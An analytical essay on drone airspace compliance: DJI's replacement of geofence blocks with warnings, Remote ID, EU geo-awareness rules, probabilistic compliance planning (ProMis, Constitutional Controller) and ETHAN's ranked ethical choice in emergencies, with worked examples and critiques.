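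According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*, DJI drones with a European class label have relied only on national authorities' zone data since January 2026.

### Why DJI gave up blocking

DJI explains its reasons most fully in *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, Hollister's interview with Adam Welsh, its head of global policy, and Wayne Baker, who works with police and fire services. Welsh's main argument is that aviation law makes the operator responsible. A Cessna does not restrict where its pilot can fly, and the pilot has to know where flying is legal. *Geo-Zones*, a guide from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), similarly makes drone pilots responsible for checking and complying with the zones before and during each flight.

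Hollister objected that fences stop people from driving onto a military base. Baker replied that the bases, not car makers, put up those fences. Welsh said DJI had considered keeping blocks around the most sensitive places but decided that even those would take responsibility away from the operator.

DJI's practical objection was that blocks stopped people who had permission to fly. Welsh estimated that about half of urban areas in the United States lie in controlled airspace. A roof surveyor there could get instant approval through LAANC, the automated approval system, and then miss the approved time slot while waiting for DJI to lift its block. The company tried to answer within an hour, around the clock, but even an hour could be too long for fire crews helping in a neighbouring district. Baker gave the example of a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather. Neither man could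 point to a death or injury that a delay had caused, although Baker thought it reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances.

A drone receives a new temporary restriction only if its owner connects it to the internet. Welsh argued that a hard lock over a wildfire could therefore stop firefighters who had updated their drones but not sightseers who hadn't. For the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, DJI had chosen a zone that users could unlock themselves, but one of its drones still hit a firefighting plane there.

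DJI also argues that a manufacturer is a poor source of airspace law. It had based its airport zones on an international template that did not always match the data of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation warned pilots that DJI's limits might differ from Swiss law. Errors are more dangerous when they leave out a real restriction, because a pilot whose drone stops at some boundaries may well assume that it will stop at all of them. The UK Civil Aviation Authority reported in a safety notice that wrong airspace information in manufacturers' systems had contributed to incidents in which pilots did not know that they were in restricted airspace.

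This last argument is sound, but it only justifies correcting the maps, not replacing blocks with warnings. DJI did both in the same update, although software can block flight at an official boundary as easily as at one the company invented.

Other motives may have played a part. Welsh acknowledged that the work of unlocking had grown "exponentially" but said that saving money was never the focus. DJI also denied any link to American politics, at a time when it faced a possible import ban. (According to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*, the United States banned new sales of foreign-made drones that December.)

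### Schulman's objection

Brendan Schulman ran DJI's policy work while it was building the zones, and he criticised their removal within a day. In posts that The Verge quotes, he said the change could have an enormous impact, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. He also cited "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety when its designers matched it to the risk. He had promoted such a design himself, in comments that Sensors and Systems quotes. It was a later version of GEO that replaced simpler airport zones with three-dimensional "bow ties" fitted to the paths of arriving and departing aircraft.

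A former member of a counter-drone team writes in Commercial UAV News that the blocks let police find and talk to pilots before their drones left the ground. Dozens of times, his team saw a DJI drone or its controller switch off and on again inside airspace it was protecting, evidently because the pilot was trying to work out why the motors would not start. He agrees with DJI that pilots are responsible for checking the airspace, and he says a code or a hack could always defeat the blocks. He still expected more incidents without them.

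DJI replied that similar changes in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk". This is thin evidence, because the oldest of those changes was a year old and three countries had joined only in June. When The Verge asked whether DJI had analysed the risk beforehand, the company described the history of geofencing and the arrival of Remote ID and repeated its sentence about Europe, but cited no study. Schulman's posts did not set out his evidence either, so we cannot tell from the exchange how large the effect is.

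Much of the disagreement arises because Welsh and Schulman have different pilots in mind. Welsh says that geofencing was never going to stop a bad actor, who could wrap the GPS receiver in tin foil. Schulman is worried about people who don't know the rules. A warning may work nearly as well as a block for these pilots, if they read and believe it. The two methods differ most for pilots who see the warning and dismiss it because they are in a hurry or think the risk is small. Neither DJI nor Schulman says how many pilots do this.

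### Remote ID and punishment after the flight

Without the block, preventing violations depends more on operators' fear of getting caught. For this, DJI relies on Remote ID, which it compares to a licence plate. The drone broadcasts a radio message throughout its flight. Under the American rule, the message contains an identifier for the drone, its position, altitude and speed, the position of the control station, and the time. Anyone in range can read it with a suitable receiver, including some phones. Connecting the identifier to a name requires registration records, which the public cannot search.

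European law has a similar provision. Delegated Regulation 2019/945, the EU's product rules for drones, defines "direct remote identification" as a local broadcast that people can receive without physical access to the aircraft (European Commission, 2025).

Remote ID broadcasts a drone's location but does not control its flight. If the parcel drone enters the helipad zone, a police officer with a receiver can see where it is and perhaps phone the operator. In most cases, the broadcast helps establish who was responsible after a violation. It can prevent a flight only by deterring the operator beforehand.

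Deterrence depends on reliably identifying operators, and Remote ID has gaps. In the United States, drones under 250 grams don't have to broadcast. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) notes that GEO used to keep these light models out of restricted areas, and that their owners can switch Remote ID off. Such a drone can now enter a restricted zone without being blocked or broadcasting. The drone in the Los Angeles collision was in this weight class. DJI told Hollister that it didn't know whether the drone had been broadcasting, and that it had given the FBI the buyer's email and shipping address. According to an article in Commercial UAV News, many owners of older drones probably ignore the rule, and some Remote ID technologies have technical limits.

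The old system also identified users, though DJI doesn't mention this when it defends the change. To unlock a blue zone, a user needed an account verified by phone number or credit card, and DJI said its verification partners might give those details to investigators. An Enhanced Warning Zone doesn't require a verified account, so DJI gave up one way of tracing offenders while telling the public to rely on another.

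The European Commission wants to close some of the gaps by strengthening "identification and accountability" (quoted in DroneLife, 2026). According to Unmanned Airspace, it planned to propose measures by the third quarter of 2026 that would extend remote identification to drones above 100 grams and prevent a drone from taking off until someone has entered an operator number. The second measure would be a hard constraint in the aircraft, but its purpose is to make the operator accountable, and it would not restrict the drone's route.

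Holding operators responsible also assumes they can find out what the rule is. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press challenged an FAA notice that banned drones near Department of Homeland Security vehicles, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. Some of those vehicles were unmarked, so no pilot could check where the ban applied. 404 Media's *FAA Scraps Civil and Criminal Penalties for Flying Drones Near ICE Vehicles* reported that the FAA later withdrew the notice and dropped the penalties. Software could not have blocked flight around those vehicles either without data on their locations.

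### What European law requires: a warning

Regulation 2019/945 defines "geo-awareness" as a function that uses data from the member states to detect a potential breach of airspace limits and alerts the remote pilot in time to act. The definition does not include blocking the breach. An amending text from EASA also requires an alert when the drone's positioning or navigation is too poor for the function to work. According to the German federal government's *Interface for drone manufacturers*, drones in classes C1 to C3 must have geo-awareness.

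A technical standard published in March 2026 sets out how manufacturers can show that they comply. iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* reproduces its scope, along with part of a 2020 draft. The function must cover a zone's horizontal and vertical boundaries and the hours when it applies. Geofencing, which the draft defines as an automatic manoeuvre that keeps the drone out of the zone "without any pilot action", is optional. If a manufacturer includes it, it must work smoothly with the flight controls.

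DJI presented its 2024 update as aligning with European rules. Those rules called for official zone data and alerts, but they also allowed manufacturers to keep blocking flights, so removing the blocks was DJI's own decision.

Parrot's *How to use the Geoawareness feature in FreeFlight 7?* describes a minimal form of geoawareness. An orange message appears ten seconds before the drone enters a forbidden zone. The pilot can turn the feature off in the settings and remains responsible for respecting the zone.

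### When nobody is watching the screen

These rules are for the "open" category, in which the pilot normally has to keep the drone in sight. DJI's examples also involve a pilot with a controller. The parcel drone flies beyond anyone's sight, and perhaps nobody is looking at its display.

Suppose the parcel drone gives the same ten-second alert. At 12 metres per second, it is 120 metres from the helipad zone when the message appears. It must start its stopping procedure 27 metres out, as calculated earlier, so a supervisor has just under eight seconds to notice the message, understand it and send a command. A supervisor watching only this drone could do that, but one dealing with another drone's fault might not, and the parcel drone would then enter the zone about two seconds after the last chance to stop it. Many such flights already take place. DroneLife reports that one company's software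 supports more than 1,800 commercial BVLOS operations a day in the United States.

A warning before take-off is more useful. If the planning software reports that the direct route crosses the edge of the helipad zone, the operator has time to choose another route or ask for permission. But a warning can't help with events the operator can't know about in advance, such as a gust that pushes the drone off course or a stranger who walks under it. Restrictions that begin during the flight are also a problem, and the 2020 draft of the European standard assumes that zones need no update while the drone is in the air.

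Even if nobody acts on a warning, it leaves an entry in the flight log. An investigator can use that entry to show that the system detected the boundary and that the company had not arranged for anyone to respond.

Welsh's principle that the operator should be in control "at all times" fits such a flight badly. Hollister had always taken it to mean that a pilot must be able to see the aircraft and keep it from hitting things, and on that reading an unwatched drone breaks the principle wherever it flies. Defenders of operator responsibility can use a broader version, in which the law can hold a delivery company responsible for its choice of route, software and number of drones per supervisor, even if nobody touches a control. The law would punish violations but let the company decide how to avoid them. If warnings are useless on its flights, the company can install an automatic geofence.

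This answer is reasonable, but it means that something other than a warning has to stop the drone when nobody is watching the flight. The remaining dispute with supporters of blocking is over who may switch the block off. The answer also depends on violations costing the company more than they save. Suppose that flying around the helipad zone costs an extra 50 cents per delivery and the fine for crossing it is 1,000 dollars. The detour is cheaper only if more than one crossing in 2,000 ends in a fine. Remote ID can raise that proportion only if somebody near the hospital has a receiver switched on and a reason to check it.

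## The case for treating compliance as a probability

A block and a warning both depend on correctly determining which side of a boundary the drone is on. But the map may be several metres out, the position estimate has errors too, and wind can push the drone off its planned path. Simon Kohaut and colleagues at TU Darmstadt and the Honda Research Institute Europe therefore argue that software should compute a compliance probability, which is how likely a position is to satisfy all the rules given these uncertainties, instead of simply labelling the position legal or illegal.

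ProMis (Probabilistic Mission Design) is an open-source framework that estimates the errors in a map, combines them with rules written as logic, and produces a second map showing the probability of compliance at each point. A planner can then use the second map to choose a route.

### Estimating the errors in a map

Flade, Kohaut and colleagues (2024) point out in *StaR Maps* that paper maps often included estimates of their positional error, while digital maps usually don't. ProMis relies on OpenStreetMap, a free, volunteer-edited map that mixes amateur and professional surveys without recording how accurate each one is.

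StaR Maps, short for Statistical Relational Maps, make up for this by simulating the error. The software makes many copies of the map, typically 50, and randomly shifts the features in each one. It can also rotate or stretch them. For any position, it then checks in every copy whether the position is over a certain type of feature, such as a playground, and measures the distance to the nearest one. If the position is over a playground in 10 of the 50 copies, "over playground" gets a probability of 0.2. For distance, the software uses the mean and standard deviation of the 50 measurements to build a normal distribution.

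Suppose the mapped position of the hospital helipad has an error with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The rule to stay at least 500 metres away then gives these probabilities:

| Mapped distance from the helipad | Probability of being at least 500 m away |
|---|---|
| 490 m | 0.0004 |
| 495 m | 0.05 |
| 500 m | 0.50 |
| 505 m | 0.95 |
| 510 m | 0.9996 |

A geofence treats 499 metres as illegal and 501 as legal. Treating compliance as a probability gives the two positions scores of 0.37 and 0.63, which better reflects what anyone can know from the map.

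The probabilities are only as accurate as the assumed error, and OpenStreetMap doesn't provide error estimates. Flade and colleagues gave every feature the same invented error, which they call a "stark simplification". They also warn that normal distributions don't describe all such data accurately. For example, a normal distribution gives some probability to negative distances close to a feature, which are impossible.

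Fifty copies are also too few to estimate small risks. If the drone is over the playground in none of them, the software records a probability of zero. But a true probability of nearly 6 per cent would produce that result one time in twenty.

### Rules as logic clauses

A ProMis rule is a clause with a conclusion and the conditions that make it true. Under one example rule in *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an operator can see the drone over land within 50 metres in fog or 100 metres in clear air. The program sets the chance of fog at 0.1 and of clear air at 0.9. At 80 metres, the operator can see the drone only if the air is clear, so the probability is 0.9.

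To combine several rules, the software lists every combination of facts that satisfies them all. It multiplies the probabilities of the facts within each combination and adds up the results:

P(C | x, z) = Σ Π P(fact)

C stands for compliance with all the rules, x for the drone's state and z for its sensor readings. The product Π runs over the facts in one combination, and the sum Σ over all the satisfying combinations.

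Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025), in *The Constitutional Controller*, print a short program for a small drone flying among coloured blocks. It must not fly over red blocks, must stay more than 0.1 metres from yellow ones, and must fly slower than 0.8 metres per second over green ones. The program describes one position as follows:

- the chance of being over red is 0.2;
- the distance to yellow is normal(1.0, 0.2), a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 metre and a standard deviation of 0.2;
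- the chance of being over green is 0.1;
- the speed is normal(0.3, 0.1), in metres per second.

The drone satisfies the red rule with probability 0.8. The yellow limit is 4.5 standard deviations below the expected distance, so the drone satisfies that rule with probability 0.999997. It breaks the green rule only if it is over green and also too fast. The speed limit is five standard deviations above the expected speed, so this is extremely unlikely. Three combinations satisfy all the rules:

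| Over red | Far enough from yellow | Over green | Below 0.8 m/s | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 0.72 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.08 |
| No | Yes | No | No | 0.0000002 |

The total is about 0.80, and nearly all of the remaining 0.20 is the risk of being over red.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the facts are independent. If the camera that located the blocks was slightly misaligned, their estimated positions would all be off in the same direction, and a drone that was unexpectedly over red might also be unexpectedly close to yellow. This hardly matters in the example, where the other two rules are almost certain to hold, but it could in a narrow gap between a red block and a yellow one.

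### A landscape of probabilities

ProMis repeats this calculation across the flight area to produce what Kohaut and colleagues call a probabilistic mission landscape. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* applies a single set of rules to a city park, a bay on the Baltic Sea, a major road junction and the tracks near a railway station. The rules allow flight within the operator's sight, over parks, or close to roads and railways, as long as the drone has enough battery to return. The same rules produce a different landscape for each place because the maps differ.

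Kohaut and colleagues computed these scenarios without any real flights and wrote the rules themselves for illustration. The experiment shows that one program can work in many places, but it does not test whether the probabilities are right or whether a lawyer would accept the rules as a statement of the law.

The random shifts cannot reveal a building that is missing from the map. To detect such buildings, Kohaut and colleagues trained an image model called ChangeFormer to compare older and newer satellite photographs and estimate the probability of change at each point. A rule can then exclude places that have probably changed. In their example, the model missed some construction sites but found a building that was not yet in OpenStreetMap.

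An operator who cannot write logic clauses can describe the rules in ordinary language. Kohaut and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek an example program and had it translate an operator's description into the same form. They show the resulting program and a landscape of Central Park. The logic software rejects code with syntax errors and can send the error back to the model for correction. But if the model writes "within 50 metres" where the operator meant "at least 50 metres away", the software cannot detect the mistake and would compute an exact probability for the wrong rule. The paper gives no error rate for these translations.

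Computing time limits what ProMis can do in the air. The time grows in proportion to the number of points, so doubling the resolution in both directions roughly quadruples it. Each point is independent, so a computer can work on many at once. The experiments used a desktop processor with eight cores. The software can also start with a coarse grid of 10 by 10 points and add more where the landscape changes most, which gives a more accurate landscape than an even grid with the same number of points.

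Even so, Kohaut and colleagues say that ProMis's running time currently limits its use in changing surroundings. Unlike a hospital, the stranger with the dog outside the customer's house keeps moving. *Reactive Knowledge Representation and Asynchronous Reasoning* (2026) addresses this problem with Resin, a language for rule programs whose inputs arrive and change at different times.

### Clearance, explanation and optimisation

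An operator wants to know whether the whole flight may go ahead. Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Probabilistic Clearance, Explanation and Optimization*, answer this by averaging the probability of a violation over the N waypoints of a route:

J = (1/N) Σ (1 − P)

The route gets clearance if J is below a chosen threshold. If it fails, the software begins an explanation step, in which it varies settings such as the pilot's licence and the time of day and reports how much each one affects the result. In the optimisation step, it then looks for the combination of settings and route with the lowest J.

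In one example, a drone has to cross a city park. A pilot with a standard licence is refused clearance by day and has no valid route by night, but gets clearance with a special licence. The test used a grid of 25 by 25 points over a square kilometre, so the points were about 40 metres apart. One rule allows flight within 5 metres of a minor road, and a strip that narrow can easily fall between the points.

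Averaging has a more serious flaw. Suppose the parcel drone's 5-kilometre route has 1,000 waypoints, one every 5 metres, and 200 metres of the route cross the edge of the helipad zone. The 40 waypoints inside the zone have a compliance probability of 0.01, and the other 960 have 0.99. J is then 0.049, so a threshold of 0.05 lets the drone fly through the zone. On a 1-kilometre route with the same crossing, J is 0.21 and the same threshold rules out the flight. The longer route passes only because it has more waypoints outside the zone, which lower the average.

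Kohaut and colleagues recognise that long journeys can offset bad stretches in this way, and suggest a second threshold that removes such stretches from the route search. They see this threshold as something to add where needed, but it is essential for a rule meant as a hard constraint.

### Routing drones over Paris

Kohaut, Hohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design*, tested the approach on a much larger map. They introduced the Constitutional Language, or CoLa, in which an operator can write a flight's rules and other aims in one program, which they call the drone's "constitution". They then planned two routes in each of 169 squares covering a 13-by-13-kilometre area of Paris, with a map error that had a standard deviation of 3 metres.

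Besides compliance, the planner took into account energy, noise, radio reception and the risk of injuring people. For each trip, it produced a range of routes that balanced these aims differently. The paper then measures the share of routes that fail clearance as the required average probability of compliance rises from 0 to 1. The area under the resulting curve, called the "rejection area", equals one minus the routes' average compliance probability, so lower is better.

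| Routes chosen for | Standard licence | Expanded licence |
|---|---|---|
| Least energy | 0.791 | 0.112 |
| Least noise | 0.188 | 0.056 |
| Highest compliance | 0.213 | 0.037 |
| A balance of all aims | 0.384 | 0.075 |

With a standard licence, even the routes chosen for compliance had an average compliance probability of only about 0.79. The quietest routes did slightly better, probably because they follow main roads, where the invented rules allow flight. The expanded licence improved every result because it removed most of the rules, but Kohaut and colleagues note that an operator may have no one available who holds one.

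The rules themselves appear to contain a mistake that no probability calculation would reveal. Below 100 metres, a drone flown under a standard licence is supposed to stay over parks or near larger roads. Looser rules for flight below 200 and below 300 metres also let it fly close to buildings, and the 300-metre rule lets it fly near stadiums by day. But the printed program joins the three rules with "or". Since a drone at 50 metres is also below 300, it can always use the loosest rule, and the strict one has no effect. The paper describes the rules as changing with altitude, so the software may have applied them differently.

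CoLa also cannot express time constraints, which Kohaut and colleagues say aviation rules might require. For example, it can limit how close the drone comes to a garden, but not how long the drone stays there.

The software set up the landscape and found the first routes within minutes. Refining the routes took far longer, so the authors propose computing a network of routes before flight. That would suit a parcel company that flies the same streets every day, as long as something else handles any changes since the routes were computed.

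### The drone's estimate of its own errors

Even with a perfectly accurate map, a drone can break a rule because it doesn't follow its planned path exactly. The Constitutional Controller accounts for this with what Kohaut and colleagues call "self-doubt", an estimate of how far the drone strays from its planned position. A neural network learns to make this estimate from test flights at different speeds, headings and controller settings.

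The planner then averages the compliance probability over all the places the drone might end up. Suppose a planned position has a compliance probability of 0.99, but at high speed the drone has a 30 per cent chance of drifting to a place where the probability is 0.50. The average is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.50, or about 0.84. At a lower speed, the drone drifts less, so the average for the same planned position is higher.

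Kohaut and colleagues tested this with a Crazyflie, a quadcopter small enough to fly indoors. It flew back and forth between two landing sites and could take a short but risky route through the middle, a medium-length route over green blocks, where a speed limit applied, or a long route without restrictions. An image model located the blocks. The baseline was ProMis, which used the same rules, map and route search but did not model self-doubt.

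Each system made 15 flights at each of three speeds: 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second. The baseline always took the central path and crashed into the yellow blocks in 11 of its 45 flights, all at the highest speed. The Constitutional Controller switched paths as the speed increased and never crashed. When it could also choose its speed, it flew fast at first, slowed down for the green blocks and then sped up again.

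This is good evidence that a planner should take control errors into account. It is much weaker evidence for using probabilities instead of fixed limits, because the experiment had no baseline with a simple safety margin. An engineer could have measured the largest errors in the same test flights and kept the drone that much further from the yellow blocks, which might have prevented the crashes too. At 0.5 metres per second, the baseline flew the risky path 15 times without a crash, so the controller's extra caution there had no visible benefit. The paper also reports high compliance probabilities for the controller, but it calculates them with the same kind of model that planned the flights, so only the crashes are an independent check.

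A drone can also use the rules to predict what others will do. In *The Constitutional Filter*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2024) track a moving vehicle by assuming that it probably obeys certain rules, and learn from its behaviour how far to trust that assumption. They tested the method on real shipping data. If a vessel ignores the rules, the filter gives them less weight and returns to ordinary tracking. A parcel drone could track other drones in a similar way, since some of them will also break the rules.

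### Why the published method is soft

The Constitutional Controller computes compliance carefully, but then treats it as one cost among others. Its planner chooses the path with the lowest total of

−α log P + other costs

at each point along the way. P is the compliance probability, corrected for self-doubt, and α is a weight that the designer chooses. The logarithm (here the natural one) turns a low probability into a high cost:

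| Compliance probability | Cost with α = 1 | Cost with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 27.6 |

Suppose each second of flight adds a penalty of 1, α is 1, and the direct route has one point with a compliance probability of 0.01, which adds a penalty of about 4.6. The drone will take a detour that adds 3 seconds. If the detour adds 6, the drone flies through the point, where it is 99 per cent likely to break a rule. Ten such points add a penalty of 46, so the drone still will not take a detour that adds 50 seconds. A larger α only lengthens the detour the drone will take, as with the earlier penalty for passing close to a pedestrian.

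The cost is infinite only if P is exactly zero, and the method cannot reliably produce a zero. A normal distribution never gives a distance rule a probability of exactly zero. The map copies give zero if a point is over a playground in all 50 of them, but with more copies the estimate might become 0.001, which would reduce the cost from infinity to about 7. The number of copies should not determine whether the playground is off limits.

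Kohaut and colleagues acknowledge that lowering the weight α would make the controller take the risky path at medium speed, as the baseline did. They also say that setting α to zero "perfectly recovers" the baseline. That is hard to reconcile with their formula, because α = 0 removes the rules from the planner, but the experiment's baseline used the rules with α = 2.

A soft penalty may still work for disturbing fewer people in the gardens, but whether the drone stays out of a hospital's protected airspace should not depend on how late the parcel is.

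### A minimum probability as a hard limit

A designer can restore the hard limit by requiring a minimum compliance probability at every point:

P ≥ p_min

Before it looks for a route, the planner deletes every point where the probability of compliance is below the threshold. It can still weigh time against risk among the remaining points, but it can't restore a deleted point to save time. If no route is left, the drone doesn't fly. *Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* mentions such a threshold for separating valid from invalid missions, and the threshold for removing bad stretches of a route works the same way.

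For a simple distance rule, setting a minimum probability of compliance has the same effect as increasing the required distance. With the map error of 3 metres, a minimum of 0.95 keeps the parcel drone about 505 metres from the helipad, 0.99 keeps it 507 metres away, and 0.999 about 509. If the map error were 10 metres, a minimum of 0.99 would keep it 523 metres away. In the braking drone example, an engineer added 3 metres for position error, whereas here the margin is calculated from the quality of the data and a stated risk.

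The planner could use probabilities to decide where the fence should be, and a deterministic filter could then keep the drone behind it. This combination would bring the probabilistic view much closer to blocking. Without the filter, a threshold in the planner controls only the planned route. The Constitutional Controller can recalculate the compliance probability during flight. Kohaut and colleagues suggest using a low value to trigger an emergency routine, but their experiments did not test one.

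The law seldom states its limits as probabilities. A rule that forbids flight within 500 metres of a helipad makes no exception for drones that were 95 per cent likely to be outside that distance. If the parcel drone is at 498 metres, it has broken the rule, however good the calculation was. The 95 per cent threshold may still affect who is to blame. Where liability depends on reasonable care, the operator can use the calculation to show that it took the risk seriously, but a prosecutor can use it to show that the company knowingly accepted a 5 per cent chance of a violation.

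Aviation already accepts stated risks, such as the target of one failure per billion flight hours, and a regulator could set a minimum compliance probability in the same way. But a test on 50 copies of a map with an invented error could not come close to showing that a drone meets such a strict target.

A regulator would also have to specify what the probability applies to. Suppose a route passes 20 points that each have a compliance probability of 0.99. If all 20 depend on the same map error, the probability for the whole route may be close to 0.99. If their errors are independent, it is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The landscape gives only a probability for each point, so it cannot distinguish between these cases. Even if the risk for a whole flight is 1 per cent, a company with 1,000 flights a day should expect about ten violations daily.

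One threshold for all the rules also treats every violation as equally serious. With a minimum of 0.95, the parcel drone may take a 5 per cent risk of entering a helicopter's approach path, just as it may take a 5 per cent risk of straying a metre outside its route. A designer could compute the probability of complying with each rule separately and require 0.9999 for the helipad but only 0.9 for the route, but someone must then decide which violations are more serious.

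## The case for ranking rules so that a graver one prevails

Supporters of ranking want to decide before the flight which violations are more serious, because some emergencies leave no lawful option. A drone that is losing power may be able to reach only a road, a garden or a crowd, and landing on any of them breaks some rule. Software that excludes every forbidden action then has no options left, as also happens in the control loop when two limits conflict. The drone then comes down wherever it is.

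Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that society expects a human pilot to disregard the Rules of the Air if that is necessary to save a life. Writing about norms in general, Bench-Capon says in *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* that it is usually undesirable to make a forbidden action impossible, because there is sometimes an overriding reason to do it.

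He also explains why breaking a rule may do no harm. Lawmakers want to prevent a bad outcome, but they can't know in advance which actions will cause it, so they forbid every action that might. In his example, a train must wait outside a narrow tunnel even though entering usually wouldn't cause a crash. The helipad rule in the running example works the same way. If no helicopter is near, a drone that crosses the edge of the zone in an emergency endangers nobody.

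### How ETHAN picks a plan

ETHAN is a prototype control program for uncrewed aircraft. Dennis and colleagues built it around a "rational agent", which chooses actions on the basis of stored beliefs, goals and plans. In normal operation it uses ready-made plans, and the researchers assume that engineers have already verified these against the Rules of the Air. The ethical reasoning starts only when no plan applies, or when the agent has tried a plan and it isn't working. It then has four steps:

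1. The agent sends its current goal to a separate planner, with a list of the ethical concerns that apply in this phase of the flight.
2. The planner returns new plans and notes which concerns each one might violate.
3. The agent compares these notes and carries out the plan with the least grave violations.
4. If that plan fails, the agent crosses it off and tries the next best.

In one scenario, another aircraft flies straight at the drone. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder matches it. The planner offers three alternatives. A left turn breaks the turn-right rule. A return to base risks a collision with an aircraft. An emergency landing carries the same collision risk, could hit objects on the ground and breaks the rule against flying below 500 feet. The agent turns left. When the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base.

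### The policy and the comparison rule

An ethical policy is a set of principles with an order of gravity. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, write it as

Pol = ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩

Here 𝔼 is a finite set of principles. Each principle, Eφ, means that the agent treats it as unethical to cause or allow φ to be false, where φ might be "nobody is harmed". Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is no more unethical than violating φ₂, so graver principles rank lower in the order. The policy must compare every pair of principles, though two may tie. It also includes an empty principle that nothing can violate, so that any real violation is worse than none.

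"Do not harm people" is too general for software to apply directly. Moving ten metres to the left may hurt someone if the aircraft is on the ground but not if it is in the air. ETHAN therefore stores each concern as E(c, φ, i), where c is the context, such as landing, φ is a concrete outcome to avoid in that context, and i is its rank, with higher numbers for graver violations.

Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of concerns that plans p₁ and p₂ violate. Plan p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if either of these conditions holds:

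- S₂ contains a concern with a higher rank than every concern in S₁;
- S₁ contains fewer concerns than S₂ at some rank i, and the two sets match one for one at every rank above i.

(As printed, the first condition compares S₂ with itself, which is clearly a slip.) If neither plan beats the other, they are equally ethical.

### The emergency landing

In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and the agent cannot find a safe landing site. The planner returns three options. This table shows how many concerns each one violates, with the ranks in brackets:

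| Landing site | People (5) | Critical infrastructure (4) | Objects on the ground (3) | 500-foot rule (2) | Own aircraft (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field with people | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty public road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The comparison rule amounts to reading each row as a whole number and choosing the lowest, as long as no entry exceeds nine. The numbers are 1,111, 10,010 and 1,010, so the agent lands on the road. The power lines and the road tie at rank 4, and the objects on the ground break the tie. The 500-foot rule makes no difference because every option breaks it. A drone that treated that rule as a hard constraint could not land at any of the three sites.

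Ranking the rules prevents many minor violations from outweighing a serious one, as they can when penalties are added up. Under ETHAN's rule, no amount of property damage can justify landing on people.

### A parcel drone with a failing battery

Suppose the parcel drone's battery starts to fail over the gardens, leaving 20 seconds of controlled flight. Its planner finds four sites within reach. The ranks are again illustrative:

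| Landing site | Concerns at stake | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Empty fenced garden | Entering private land, damaging the drone | 2, 1 |
| Street with parked cars | Damaging property, damaging the drone | 3, 1 |
| Lawn inside the helipad zone | Entering protected airspace | 4 |
| School playground at break time | Harming people | 5 |

The agent chooses the garden. If a resident walks out of the house, the garden also involves a rank 5 violation, so the agent switches to the street. If the stranger with the dog then steps into the road, the agent switches to the helipad lawn. A geofence would have blocked the lawn, although that choice is plainly better than hitting someone.

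If the lawn is too far away, the agent must choose between a garden with one person in it, a street with one person and a playground with 40 children. Landing at any of them involves a violation of rank 5, so the rule compares the lower ranks. Landing in the street would also damage parked cars, and landing in the garden would also mean entering private land, but landing on the playground involves no other violation. The agent therefore lands on the playground.

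This happens because Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. One fix is to list each person at risk as a separate rank 5 violation. The playground then has 40 violations and the other sites have one each, so the agent returns to the garden.

Counting people still doesn't distinguish a near-certain injury from a chance of one in 10,000. A compliance probability could make that distinction, but someone would have to decide how likely a violation must be before the planner records it. Dennis and Fisher (2018) acknowledge in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that researchers do not yet know to what extent these records need to include severity and uncertainty. Dennis's 2023 slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, still list the treatment of risk as future work.

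A ranking is also useful only while the drone can still reach more than one place and the planner has time to find them. If the battery fails completely at 60 metres, the drone hits the ground in about 3.5 seconds, and a quadcopter without power cannot steer.

### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues wanted evidence that regulators could use when certifying an aircraft, so they used model checking. A model checker explores every possible run of a program within a model of its surroundings and tests whether a stated property holds in each one. They applied it to the intruder scenario, letting the intruder appear or disappear at any point and each emergency plan succeed or fail. Each check explored 54 states and took less than half a minute.

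They verified four properties, one for each concern. The property for the gravest is

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

Here φ₄ is the concern about colliding with aircraft, and B means "the agent believes". Whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan risks such a collision, it also believes that every untried plan does. When the chosen plan violates a lesser concern, every untried plan must violate a concern at least as grave.

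These four properties do not cover the tie-breaking part of the rule. Similar properties for the fuel scenario would accept an agent that landed among the power lines, because both alternatives also have a violation of rank 4 or 5. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. According to Dennis, one later check ran through all combinations of violated concerns and confirmed that the aircraft always selected the least unethical plan.

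Another check used four landing sites: a field with power lines, a field with people, an empty road and an empty field. The model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

The proofs therefore show that the agent obeys its ranking, but not that the notes on the plans are true. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". For each scenario in the original prototype, the researchers wrote a simple stand-in for the planner, so the notes were correct by design. If the parcel drone's camera misses the resident in the garden, the drone can land on her without violating any property that the model checker proved.

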